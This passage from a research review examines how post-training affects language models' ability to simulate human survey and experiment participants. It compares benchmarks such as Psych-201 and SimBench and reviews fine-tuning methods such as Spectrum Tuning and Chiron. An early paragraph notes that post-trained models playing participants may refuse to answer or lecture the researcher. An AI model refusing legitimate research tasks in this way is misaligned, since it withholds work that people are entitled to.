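Later evidence was more mixed. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models as simulated human participants and found that neither kind was better in every case. Post-training helps a model follow instructions, including instructions to adopt a persona. But it also teaches models to refuse unsafe requests, so a simulated participant may decline to answer or lecture the researcher on whether the topic is acceptable. Base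 models may reflect a wider range of human views, including offensive ones, but they can be harder to steer.

Two larger comparisons have since had opposite results. Base models predict people better than post-trained models on the Psych-201 benchmark, but post-trained models have all the best scores on another benchmark, SimBench.

### Predicting a participant's next response

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, participants see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press E if the word exists or R if it does not. The transcript contains the instructions, every string and every key the participant pressed.

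The model reads a transcript up to a participant's response and gives a probability p to the response the participant made. Its penalty is −log p, as in pretraining, here called the negative log-likelihood. If the participant pressed R, the penalty is 0.22 if the model gave R a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 if it gave R a probability of 0.2. The researchers averaged this penalty over the responses of participants they had set aside for testing. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, had an average penalty of 1.557, equivalent to giving each response a probability of about 0.21. Some experiments let participants answer with any word that comes to mind, so this result is less poor than it sounds.

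The researchers tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. For each experiment, they compared a post-trained model with its base model using an effect size called Cohen's d, which is the difference in their average penalties divided by the standard deviation of the penalties. Instruction-tuned models were worse than their base models by 0.11 on average, and models extended to process images by 0.07. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, lost the most, at 0.14.

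The base model was more humanlike in almost every comparison, so the effect is consistent, but it is small, since even a d of 0.2 counts as small by the usual rule of thumb. Human likeness fell most in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

The gap has grown over time. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The assistants have fallen further behind their own base models, but because the base models improved over the same period, newer assistants do not necessarily predict people worse than older ones did.

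Post-training must change which response a model rates most likely, as well as how confident its predictions are, because post-trained models predict the right response less often than base models. Binz and colleagues found this in experiments with a fixed set of options. Overconfidence alone would raise a model's average penalty without making it right less often. Suppose people choose "unfair" over "acceptable" 70% of the time. A base model that predicts 70/30 and a post-trained model that predicts 95/5 both rank "unfair" first, so both are right 70% of the time. But the average penalty rises from 0.61 to 0.93, because the post-trained model gives only a 5% probability to the response people choose 30% of the time.

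The prompt format does not explain the result either. Assistants normally receive text with special markers that show who is speaking. When the researchers added these markers, the instruction-tuned models did even worse, so the main comparison uses plain text.

### What happens after the first round

Shapira and his co-authors found a much more lopsided result in games. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions people made while bargaining over money, negotiating a price, deciding whether to trust a seller, or playing repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each comparison, the winner was the model whose predicted probabilities correlated more strongly with what people did. The base model won 213 of the 235 comparisons that remained after the researchers excluded those in which either model put too little probability on the valid moves or both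 predicted poorly. Telling the models to predict what a human would do made no difference.

The result reversed in simpler settings. The post-trained model won 57 of 71 comparisons in games that people played only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. The result also reversed within the bargaining game, where post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

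Shapira and colleagues explain this by the difference between how people should behave and how they do. Human raters reward answers that are fair, cooperative and sensible, so post-training pushes the model toward predicting such behavior. This works quite well in one-off games, where people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the set of strategies from which neither player would gain by switching alone. The post-trained models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than the base models' (an average correlation of 0.41 against 0.28). Over many rounds, people retaliate, bluff and respond to the other player's reputation, and post-trained models predict their choices less accurately than base models do.

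Another possibility is that post-trained models make worse use of the history in the prompt. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Spectrum Tuning*. They gave Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B a few examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and tested whether the models could predict the next answer. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. But on tests with one correct answer, also with examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 cases and lowered it in two. Instruction-tuned models can still use examples to work out what the task is, but they are worse at adapting to a particular person or source.

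Both explanations could be true, and the games can't distinguish them because history and retaliation occur together. Sorensen's result suggests that the problem extends beyond games. The same problem could also explain part of the loss on Psych-201, where a transcript contains everything the participant has done so far.

### Predicting how a group splits

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a different task, using 20 datasets that include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality questionnaires. The model reads a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, then predicts what share of the group chose each option, without seeing any earlier answers.

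The score is based on the total variation distance (TVD), which is the share of predicted answers that would have to move to another option to match the human answers. If P is the human split, Q the prediction and U an even split between the options, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

A perfect prediction scores 100, and an even split scores 0. Suppose again that people split 70/30. An even split is wrong by 0.20, since 20% of the answers would have to move. A prediction of 80/20 is wrong by 0.10, half as much, and scores 50. A prediction of 95/5 is wrong by 0.25 and scores −25. So a model can know which answer is more popular and still do worse than one that knows nothing. (In practice, SimBench divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula fails when people themselves split evenly.)

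Of the 45 models the researchers tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80. The best models from other developers were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at 34.55, and DeepSeek-R1, at 34.52. Ten models scored below zero. On average, 19% of Claude's predicted answers would have to change to match the human ones, compared with 35% for an even split. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is still first in the version of *SimBench* published in 2026, but developers have released several generations of stronger models since these tests.

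SimBench includes both members of many pairs of open models. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, or internal weights.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |

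Post-training hurts the small models and helps the large ones. In every family tested, the post-trained version wins from about 14 billion parameters up.

The effect also depends on how much people disagree. Hu, Baumann and their co-authors measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly among the options. Using 13 pairs of models, they calculated the average gain from instruction tuning for groups of questions with similar entropy. Where people nearly all agreed, instruction tuning added up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.942) and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which corresponds to a split of about 76/24 on a question with two options. Instruction tuning therefore tends to do harm on questions that divide people more evenly, such as 70/30. The correlation is so strong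 partly because it is based on averages over many questions, and single questions follow the pattern much less closely.

Part of this pattern would appear even if base models contained no information about people, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that post-training destroys variety. A prediction of an even split is exactly right when the public divides evenly and becomes badly wrong as people approach full agreement. The best base model scored only 15.9, not far above the score of an even split. If base models' predictions are fairly close to an even split, they will do well on divisive questions for that reason alone.

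The researchers also used a mediation analysis to separate the effect of instruction tuning through lost entropy from its other effects. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of predictions by about 0.11. Each full unit of entropy added 15.6 points, so the loss removed 1.74 points. The other effects of instruction tuning added 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72. The researchers attribute the 6.46 points mostly to better instruction following. However, they used different methods to obtain predictions from base and post-trained models, and the 6.46 points include the benefit of the method.

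*Fair Like Us?* (2026), a study of how people and models judge the division of resources, found similar results with newer models. Models matched people's judgments best where people strongly agreed, and reasoning models such as GPT-5.6-Terra matched people less well than smaller models such as Phi-4-14B. These models differ in many other ways, so the result cannot show that reasoning training caused the difference. Extra thinking time also did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SimBench, where it scored 39.46 with a reasoning budget and 40.80 without one.

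### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Much of the conflict comes from how the studies obtain predictions. SimBench uses token probabilities for base models but asks post-trained models to write percentages, while Psych-201 uses token probabilities for all models. When SimBench tested both methods on several instruction-tuned models, written percentages scored higher for every one, and token probabilities often scored far below zero.

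The two methods measure different things. An assistant's token probabilities show how likely it is to give each reply. If post-training has taught the model to settle on one reply, those probabilities will be lopsided, whatever the model has learned about the public. When the model is asked for percentages, the split is itself the reply, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on "70 and 30" can still describe a divided public. In the title of their paper on OLMo-2, Jang, Kim and Lee say that instruction-tuned models cannot sample from distributions they can describe.

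General knowledge also helps models when they answer in written percentages, and large assistants have a lot of it. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning.

The results for OLMo-2 suggest that some post-training even improves how well a model describes a population. On SimBench, where all the versions gave written percentages, the 13B model scored −20.5 after instruction tuning and 9.4 after the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. The 32B model rose from 11.3 to 19.8, although the 7B model got worse. The two increases suggest that training on preferences doesn't simply erase what a model knows about disagreement.

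The table compares the tests in which researchers had both kinds of model. The last row shows a test that Sorensen and colleagues ran on seven datasets, mostly of human answers.

| Test | What the model predicts | Earlier answers in the prompt | Source of predictions | Usual winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psych-201 | One person's next response | Yes | Token probabilities | Base |
| Games after the first round | One person's next move | Yes | Token probabilities | Base |
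| One-off games and lotteries | Share of people choosing an option | No | Token probabilities | Post-trained |
| SimBench, large models | Share of a group choosing each option | No | Token probabilities for base models, written percentages for the others | Post-trained |
| Sorensen's seven datasets | Share of answers for each option | No | Token probabilities | Base |

Like SimBench, Sorensen's test gives the model a question with no history. When the researchers used token probabilities for both kinds of model, the base model came closer to the true distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons. The base models' advantage therefore does not depend on history alone.

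One-off games and lotteries seem to be an exception, because post-trained models did better there even when measured by token probabilities. This may be because Shapira and colleagues used correlation, which does not penalize overconfidence as the other measures do. Suppose that 40%, 50% and 60% of people choose the first option in three lotteries, and a model predicts 10%, 50% and 90%. The correlation is 1, although two of the predictions are off by 30 points. A post-trained model could therefore score higher by ranking the lotteries better, even if it exaggerated every majority.

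Other tasks may favor post-trained models for different reasons. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models matched people's similarity judgments significantly better than models without such training.

A researcher who wants to know how a public divides on one question should ask a large assistant for percentages. These may match the real distribution of answers, but they don't show how answers to different questions are related. To study that, the researcher needs several answers from the same simulated person, and if these are sampled one at a time from an assistant, its lopsided token probabilities are a problem again.

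Using base models instead is difficult. In Sorensen's tests, they put only about half their probability on valid answers when the prompt had no examples. In Shapira's games, they usually put about 90% on valid moves, but this fell below 10% with some looser prompts. The companies behind Claude and ChatGPT also do not offer researchers the base versions of their current models, so outsiders cannot test whether the best assistants on SimBench would do worse than their own base models on Psych-201.

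### Post-training that keeps the variety

If post-training narrows answers because of what it rewards, then different post-training should be able to avoid this. Sorensen and colleagues built a method for the purpose, called Spectrum Tuning. It works as follows:

1. Collect tasks that have many valid answers. The researchers used more than 90, from over 40 sources. Some consist of people's survey answers or preferences, others of interchangeable texts such as poems, and others of random numbers.
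2. Turn each task into a training text. It begins with a description, such as "a Canadian adult judges whether prices are fair", followed by several questions with that person's answers, in random order. In a fifth of the texts, leave out the description.
3. Start from the base model and train it to predict the answers, with the usual penalty −log p. The descriptions and questions carry no penalty.
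4. Go through the data only once, because a model that sees the same answers repeatedly may memorize them and become overconfident.

The training rewards both a realistic spread of answers and attention to the individual, largely because of the order of the text. When the model predicts the first answer, its input contains only the description and the question. These don't identify a particular Canadian, so the model does best by spreading its probability as Canadians in the data spread their answers. By the fifth answer, the input also contains four answers from the same person, and the model does best by adjusting to them.

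The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B in this way and tested them on data from sources not used in training. In 21 comparisons of distributions, the Spectrum-tuned models were closer to the true distribution than the base model ten times, about equal ten times and worse once. Averaged over all models and datasets, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.228 for ordinary instruction-tuned models, 0.083 for base models and 0.069 for Spectrum Tuning. The Spectrum-tuned models also assigned more than 90% of their probability to valid answers, which removes one of the main drawbacks of base models.

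The improvement over base models is modest, and some of the largest gains came on an urn-drawing task, which involves no human opinions. On a dataset of opinion surveys from many countries, the divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.077 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.091 for Llama, but did not improve for Qwen. Gemma's accuracy at predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey rose only from 42.1% to 42.6%. The gain there was mostly in how well its probabilities reflected its uncertainty.

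A further experiment shows more directly that post-training does not permanently damage a model's ability to represent a divided public. The researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to models that had already been instruction-tuned. Training on about 39,000 texts was enough to reduce the average divergence from 0.228 to 0.069, the same figure as when they started from base models.

However, models trained with Spectrum Tuning do only about as well as base models on general tests of ability, and generally worse than ordinary assistants. They also often ignore exact requirements, such as a request for an answer in five words. Sorensen and colleagues think that being the best assistant and matching a distribution may conflict so deeply that developers will need separate models. This may not matter for simulated participants, since a model that only fills in questionnaires need not be a good assistant.

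A cheaper method needs no training at all. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed the internal weights of a base model with those of its post-trained version. In the simplest form, each weight in the new model is

θ = (1 − λ) θ_base + λ θ_post-trained,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. If some weight is 0.2 in the base model and 0.6 in the post-trained one, a λ of 0.5 gives 0.4. The researchers mainly used a version that follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line, with similar results.

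They were mainly interested in calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, it was 0.02 for the base version of Gemma-3-12B and 0.53 for the post-trained version, which was usually almost certain of its answers and often wrong. An equal mixture of the two had an error of 0.27. The mixture also answered 44.1% of questions correctly, more than either the base model (42.4%) or the post-trained one (39.8%) alone.

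The researchers also tested the method on SimBench. The best mixture scored 20.4, against 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the post-trained model. These two models are probably the versions of Gemma-3-12B, since SimBench's own results list almost the same scores for them. The gain of 2.2 points over the post-trained model is small, and choosing the best of several mixtures after seeing their scores tends to inflate the gain. The mixture also scored far below Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

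Mixing weights weakens an assistant's other qualities at different rates. With λ at 0.9, Gemma-3-12B still followed instructions almost as well as the ordinary assistant (76% against 77% on a standard test). But its score for avoiding toxic text fell from 86 to 58, about two thirds of the way to the base model's 43. Anyone deploying such a mixture to real users would need to test its safety again. In a simulation of public opinion, weaker safeguards could help, because some members of the public hold offensive views. There is a hint of this in SimBench, where even the best models often did worse than a guess that divides answers evenly among the options on questionnaires about Machiavellianism and belief in conspiracy theories. But all five models in that comparison were post-trained, so it cannot show that their safeguards caused the poor results.

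Both Spectrum Tuning and mixing require access to a model's weights. Researchers can therefore use them on Gemma, Qwen and Llama, but not on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4.1, which were among the best simulators on SimBench.

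## Fine-tuning on survey answers and published experiments

Spectrum Tuning trains models on a mix of people's survey answers, poems and random numbers. Other researchers have trained models on human answers alone, then tested them on questions or experiments kept out of training. Most of them use the penalty −log p or a close variant, so their results also test the claim that this penalty itself makes answers too uniform.

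### Matching the shares in an opinion poll

Pollsters publish the share of each group of respondents that chose each answer. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compiled such figures into a dataset called SubPOP. Its training set has 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups such as Republicans, atheists and people living in the South.

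One question asks how likely it is that a woman will lose a job or promotion to a man who is no better qualified. The model reads the group and the question, and its probabilities for the option letters are its forecast. Suppose that 20% of Southerners choose "very likely", 40% "somewhat likely", 30% "not very likely" and 10% "very unlikely", while the model's forecast is 40, 40, 15 and 5%. The loss is the forward KL divergence of the forecast from the human shares:

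0.2 log(0.2/0.4) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.4) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.15) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.05) = 0.14.

A researcher could instead make 100 copies of the question, attach "very likely" to 20 of them, "somewhat likely" to 40 and so on, and train with the ordinary penalty, which has the same optimum.

Suh and colleagues compared the two targets on Llama-2-7B with a third, the group's most popular answer alone. They scored each model by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn the forecast into the human distribution. In the example above, it is 0.15 if the scale runs from 0 to 1. On held-out questions, the distance was 0.173 before fine-tuning, 0.106 after training on the shares and 0.107 after training on 100 copies. Training on the most popular answer alone reduced it only to 0.163. The model, questions and respondents were the same each time,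 so most of the benefit came from including the minority answers in the target.

The main test used OpinionQA, a set of about 500 other questions from the Pew panel, and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The researchers screened the test questions for any that meant the same as a training question. All four models were base models from 2023 and 2024.

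| Model | Pew, best prompt | Pew, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

An even split between the options scores 0.178 on the Pew questions, so Llama-2-7B knew almost nothing useful before fine-tuning. Resampling the real respondents gives 0.031, which is roughly the error that chance in choosing respondents would produce. Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32 to 40% on the Pew questions. (The paper's summary says 32 to 46%, but the results it reports for these models do not reach the upper figure.)

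The models could have improved just by learning how Americans in general answer. To check, the researchers had the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B predict the answers of people at one level of education, then compared its predictions with the real answers of people at another level. The match got worse as the two levels got further apart, as it does when real people's answers are compared. The untuned model didn't show this pattern. The training data included only two of the six levels, so the model had learned something about how opinions vary with education. Predictions improved almost as much for other groups missing from training as for the 22 included ones, although the gains were smaller for Orthodox Christians and for people of "other" race.

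More data would help, but slowly, since a quarter of the training set produced 72 to 78% of the improvement. Suh and colleagues extend the trend to estimate that Mistral-7B would reach a distance of about 0.07 with 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions. That would still be more than twice the distance of a resample.

They also fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Before fine-tuning, it scored 0.308 on the Pew questions, much worse than an even split across the answers, because it put most of its probability on a single letter. Fine-tuning on human data removed most of the error that post-training had added, lowering the score to 0.109, nearly the same as the base model's. The improvement carried over less well to the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. On that survey, the chat version scored 0.148, against 0.121 for the base model.

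The same method can also be applied to cross-national surveys. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on country-level results, training them to reduce the divergence between their first-token probabilities for each answer and the real distribution of responses. This substantially outperformed the alternatives they tried, including on questions, countries and an entire survey not used in training.

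### From polls to experiments

Experiments add a treatment to survey questions. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The experiments come from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a US program that runs studies on nationally representative samples. In one of them, participants read about the Hyundai Kona Electric and rated their first reaction to it from 1 to 5.

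An AI agent wrote the code that matched each participant's answer to the text they had read. The agent succeeded for 210 of 321 studies, meaning that its code ran and produced non-empty output. Some mismatched answers could have passed this check.

Kolluri and colleagues trained the Socrates models on individual participants' answers, holding out 40 of the 210 studies. In training, the model reads one participant's demographic profile, the text and the question. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's answer. The table compares the best Socrates model, which started from Qwen2.5-14B, with other methods, again by Wasserstein distance. It also reports individual accuracy, which is 100% minus the average error as a share of the answer scale.

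| Method | Distance | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untuned | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untuned, reasoning before it answers | 0.166 | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on answers | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on pairs of answers | 0.181 | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 0.161 | 73.2% |
| Resample of the real participants | 0.125 | – |

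Fine-tuning brought Qwen 26% closer to the human distributions and put it 13% ahead of GPT-4o. The original Qwen, which the paper calls its "base", was already instruction-tuned and did no better than guessing that answers were evenly spread. Part of the 26% may therefore come from undoing harm from post-training. Better prompting also achieved much of the gain. The fine-tuned model's lead was 9% over the original Qwen when that model reasoned before answering, and 6% over GPT-4o when its prompt included examples of how five people answered the most similar training question.

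Individual accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5% even as the distributions improved. A simulation with no differences between people can score better on average error, as the table of five invented people showed, so this drop is not evidence that the model got worse.

Fine-tuning did restore the spread of answers. On the held-out studies, with all scales running from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of answers was 0.192 for people, 0.154 for GPT-4o and 0.195 for the fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. The researchers sampled from the tuned model at a temperature of 0.6, which narrows its answers, so at a temperature of 1 the spread would probably have exceeded the human one. Training on −log p therefore does not inevitably reduce the spread.

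### When fine-tuning on people narrows the answers

Direct preference optimization trains a model to prefer a participant's own answer over a different answer that someone else gave in the same condition. The model trained this way had the best individual accuracy in the table, but it did worse on the distribution of answers than the model trained on single answers.

Suppose that people who fit a persona split 70/30 between "unfair" and "acceptable". "Unfair" is then the preferred answer in 70% of their pairs. The loss is lowest when

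σ(βΔ) = 0.7,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), Δ is the increase in the log odds of "unfair" over the starting model, and β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. Solving this gives Δ = log(0.7/0.3)/β. At β = 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of 5.4, and a model that started with the correct 70/30 split ends at about 93/7. The training data are entirely human, yet the optimum exaggerates the majority.

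*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) found this kind of narrowing in answers to the World Values Survey from 12 countries. Preference training on 15 survey questions raised the accuracy of Tulu 3 70B, an open assistant model, from 49.7 to 57.9% on six other questions. This was only 5.3 percentage points better than always giving the most common answer to each question. Training also reduced the standard deviation of the model's answers from 64% of the human figure to 50%. For Nigeria it was only 11%, compared with 70 to 87% for rich Western countries.

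Ziaei blames survey fine-tuning in general for narrowing the spread of models' answers, but the evidence is much stronger for preference training. With ordinary training on single answers, the spread of Qwen 3.5 9B fell only from 73% to 68% of the human figure. That comparison used temperature 0, which hides minority answers whatever the model has learned. Ziaei tested higher temperatures only on the two preference-trained models. The spread of one of them, Tulu, barely changed, from 50% to 51%, so its probabilities had become concentrated on a few answers. These results don't show whether the same happened to the model trained on single answers.

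The number of questions may also matter, since 15 is far fewer than SubPOP's 3,229. Reinforcement learning with a reward designed to match the human distribution did not restore the spread of answers, leaving Qwen with only 21% of the human spread.

### Building respondents from published averages

SocSci210 needs each participant's answers, which most published experiments do not release. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, found a way to train on the averages that journals print. Their model, Chiron, starts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and learns three tasks together:

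1. Measuring traits. The model reads a person's writing or questionnaire answers and estimates 109 psychological traits, such as extraversion. An added component reads the scores from the model's internal state, and the loss is the squared difference from a reference score. For many traits the reference scores come from people's own questionnaires. Others come from artificial questionnaires, or from stories that a language model wrote.
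2. Predicting individuals. The model sees some of a person's records and predicts answers that the researchers withheld. The loss is −log p for the real answer.
3. Simulating populations. The model reads an experimental scenario and predicts the answers of virtual respondents, again with −log p.

The total loss is L = L_prediction + 8 L_measurement + L_population. One model trains on all three tasks together, so the main results cannot show how much each task contributes.

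Ye and colleagues created the virtual respondents to replace the missing participants, starting with an archive of answers that various language models had given in replications of the same experiments. They first chose how many copies of each archived respondent to include, keeping the original sample size, so that the averages came as close as possible to the published ones. The answers still varied too little, because the language models had rarely given extreme ones, so the researchers changed as few answers as possible to give each condition about the published mean and standard deviation. Finally, they adjusted the conditions together until each study's own statistical analysis gave the published treatment effects. This produced 23,191 virtual respondents in 63 experiments.

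All virtual respondents in a condition share one prompt but give different answers, so Chiron learns the spread of those answers, as a model would from SubPOP's copied questions. However, very different distributions can have the same mean and standard deviation. If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 7, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. Both figures are the same if half the people answer 2 and half answer 6, although opinion is then sharply divided. Where the published statistics do not determine the shape of a distribution, or how answers to different questions are related, the virtual respondents keep the patterns of the language models that supplied the archive, and Chiron learns those patterns as if they were human.

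### Why narrow answers inflate treatment effects

Experimenters often report a treatment effect in standard deviations, as Cohen's d. If a message raises average support for a policy from 50 to 55 points and the standard deviation within each group is 20, then d = 5/20 = 0.25, a small effect. Suppose a simulation gets both means right, but its answers have a standard deviation of 5 within each group. Then d = 5/5 = 1.0, a large effect.

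Ye and colleagues tested Chiron on 15 held-out experiments from psychology and management journals. They compared it with three leading models of 2026 and with the untuned Qwen. Effect-size error is the average absolute error in d over 25 effects, and distribution error combines errors in means and standard deviations.

| Model | Effect-size error | Correlation with human effect sizes | Correct direction (of 42 effects) | Distribution error |
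|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiron | 0.224 | 0.87 | 38 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, untuned | 0.798 | 0.67 | 34 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.254 | 0.68 | 34 | 0.126 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.957 | 0.70 | 35 | 0.140 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3.895 | 0.54 | 33 | 0.164 |

Chiron's error in effect size is 82 to 94% lower than that of the three leading models. Most of this gain probably comes from restoring variation within the simulated groups, since too little variation inflates effect sizes. In one study, each leading model produced a pair of conditions with no variation at all, and an average error of 3.9 is hard to explain unless some simulated groups were nearly unanimous. Chiron's advantage is smaller in predicting the direction of an effect, which depends only on which group has the higher mean. It is right in 90.5% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 83.3%, a difference of three effects.

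The correlations suggest that a uniform loss of spread is not the whole explanation. If a model shrank the standard deviation by the same factor in every study, all its effect sizes would grow by that factor, and their correlation with the human effect sizes would stay the same. Chiron's correlation is clearly higher than the other models', so either it predicts differences between means better, or the other models lose more spread in some studies than in others.

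Dividing the leading models' differences between means by the human standard deviations would separate the two explanations, because it would show how large the models' errors are once the spread is correct. Researchers could make the same correction, without training anything, whenever they know from an earlier study or a pilot how much people vary.

The leading models are also a weak standard of comparison for effect sizes. Predicting no effect in every experiment would give an average error equal to the average size of the real effects. A d of 0.8 is large by the usual rule of thumb, so this forecast would probably beat all three models. How close it would come to Chiron's 0.224 depends on the average size of the 25 human effects.

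Chiron's realistic spread lowers its score on another measure. Of 53 statistical tests, Chiron correctly identified 20 significant effects and 14 cases without one. The other models found 29 to 31 significant effects but recognized only two to five of the cases without one. Ye and colleagues attribute Chiron's lower score to the measure ignoring correct negatives. But the reported scores imply that, even counting those, the untuned Qwen made 36 correct calls to Chiron's 34. A researcher who mainly wants to avoid false positives would prefer Chiron, but one more worried about missing real effects might choose another model.

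### Chiron's predictions for individuals

Chiron also predicted individuals' withheld answers and attributes more accurately than the other models. Its average accuracy over 29 questionnaires and other sources was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for the leading models and 0.382 for the untuned Qwen. Ye and colleagues compared it only with these language models and did not report the accuracy of always predicting the item mean or the most common answer.

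That omission matters because Chiron's training data included answers from up to 12,000 other people who took the same questionnaires. It could have become more accurate by learning the usual answer to each item, without learning anything about the person. On the 25 sources it had trained on for this task, Chiron scored 0.522 and the best of the other models scored 0.425. On four questionnaires left out of that training, its lead was smaller, at 0.391 to 0.370.

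Three of those four had still appeared in the training for measuring traits. Only SAPA, a personality survey, was entirely new. On it, Chiron scored 0.343 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.340, a difference well within the margin of error. These results are weak evidence of individual fidelity. Other researchers have examined it more directly by re-analyzing, person by person, a model tuned on SocSci210.

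### How new the held-out material was

A "held-out" test may involve new people answering familiar questions, new conditions in a familiar experiment, or a new study. The table shows how much fine-tuning reduced the distribution error in each kind of test. The papers measure this error differently, so only the percentages are roughly comparable.

| What was new | Source and model | Before | After | Reduction |
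|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in familiar studies | Kolluri and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 0.219 | 0.077 | 65% |
| Outcome questions in familiar studies | Kolluri and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 0.224 | 0.125 | 44% |
| Studies from the same program | Kolluri and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 0.219 | 0.153 | 30% |
| Questions from the same pollster | Suh and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 39% |
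| Questions from another pollster | Suh and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 0.206 | 0.121 | 41% |
| Studies from similar journals | Ye and colleagues, Chiron | 0.125 | 0.076 | 40% |

Training the model to reason before answering raised the gain on new conditions from 65% to 71%. This gain is the largest but also the least impressive, because the model had already learned how people answer the same question under the study's other conditions, and many treatments shift answers only slightly. Reusing the answers from those conditions might have done nearly as well, but Kolluri and colleagues did not test that.

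Predicting new participants in a study the model has already been trained on is even easier. Preference training on only 10% of the participants raised Llama-3-8B's individual-level accuracy from 71% to 75%, and adding more participants helped little. Some researchers now fine-tune models on data from a trial's own pilot or from a few dozen people.

The term "new study" may overstate how much Chiron's test experiments differ from its training experiments. Each experiment has a label, such as JEP_1_6a, that appears to give the journal, article and study. If so, eight of the 15 held-out experiments come from articles whose other experiments were in the training set. For example, study 6a of one article was held out, but study 6b was used for training. Experiments in one article often share questions and hypotheses, so a fairer test would hold out whole articles.

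The transfer from Pew's questions to the General Social Survey is more convincing, because a different organization wrote the questions and recruited the respondents. But both surveys ask Americans multiple-choice questions about public affairs. SocSci210 is also limited to Americans and closed questions, so neither project shows how well its models would do with people outside the United States or with open-ended questions.

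A study held out of fine-tuning may still have been in the pretraining data, because the results of many of these polls and experiments were public before developers collected the text for their models. Comparing a tuned model with its untuned version removes some of the effect of this exposure, but fine-tuning could also make it easier for a model to use results from its pretraining data. Testing models on answers that people have not yet given avoids the problem. The preregistered study *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) does this by giving models, some of them fine-tuned, the 2025 answers of Baltimore residents and having the models predict the same people's answers to new questions.

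## Fine-tuning on people's choices in laboratory tasks

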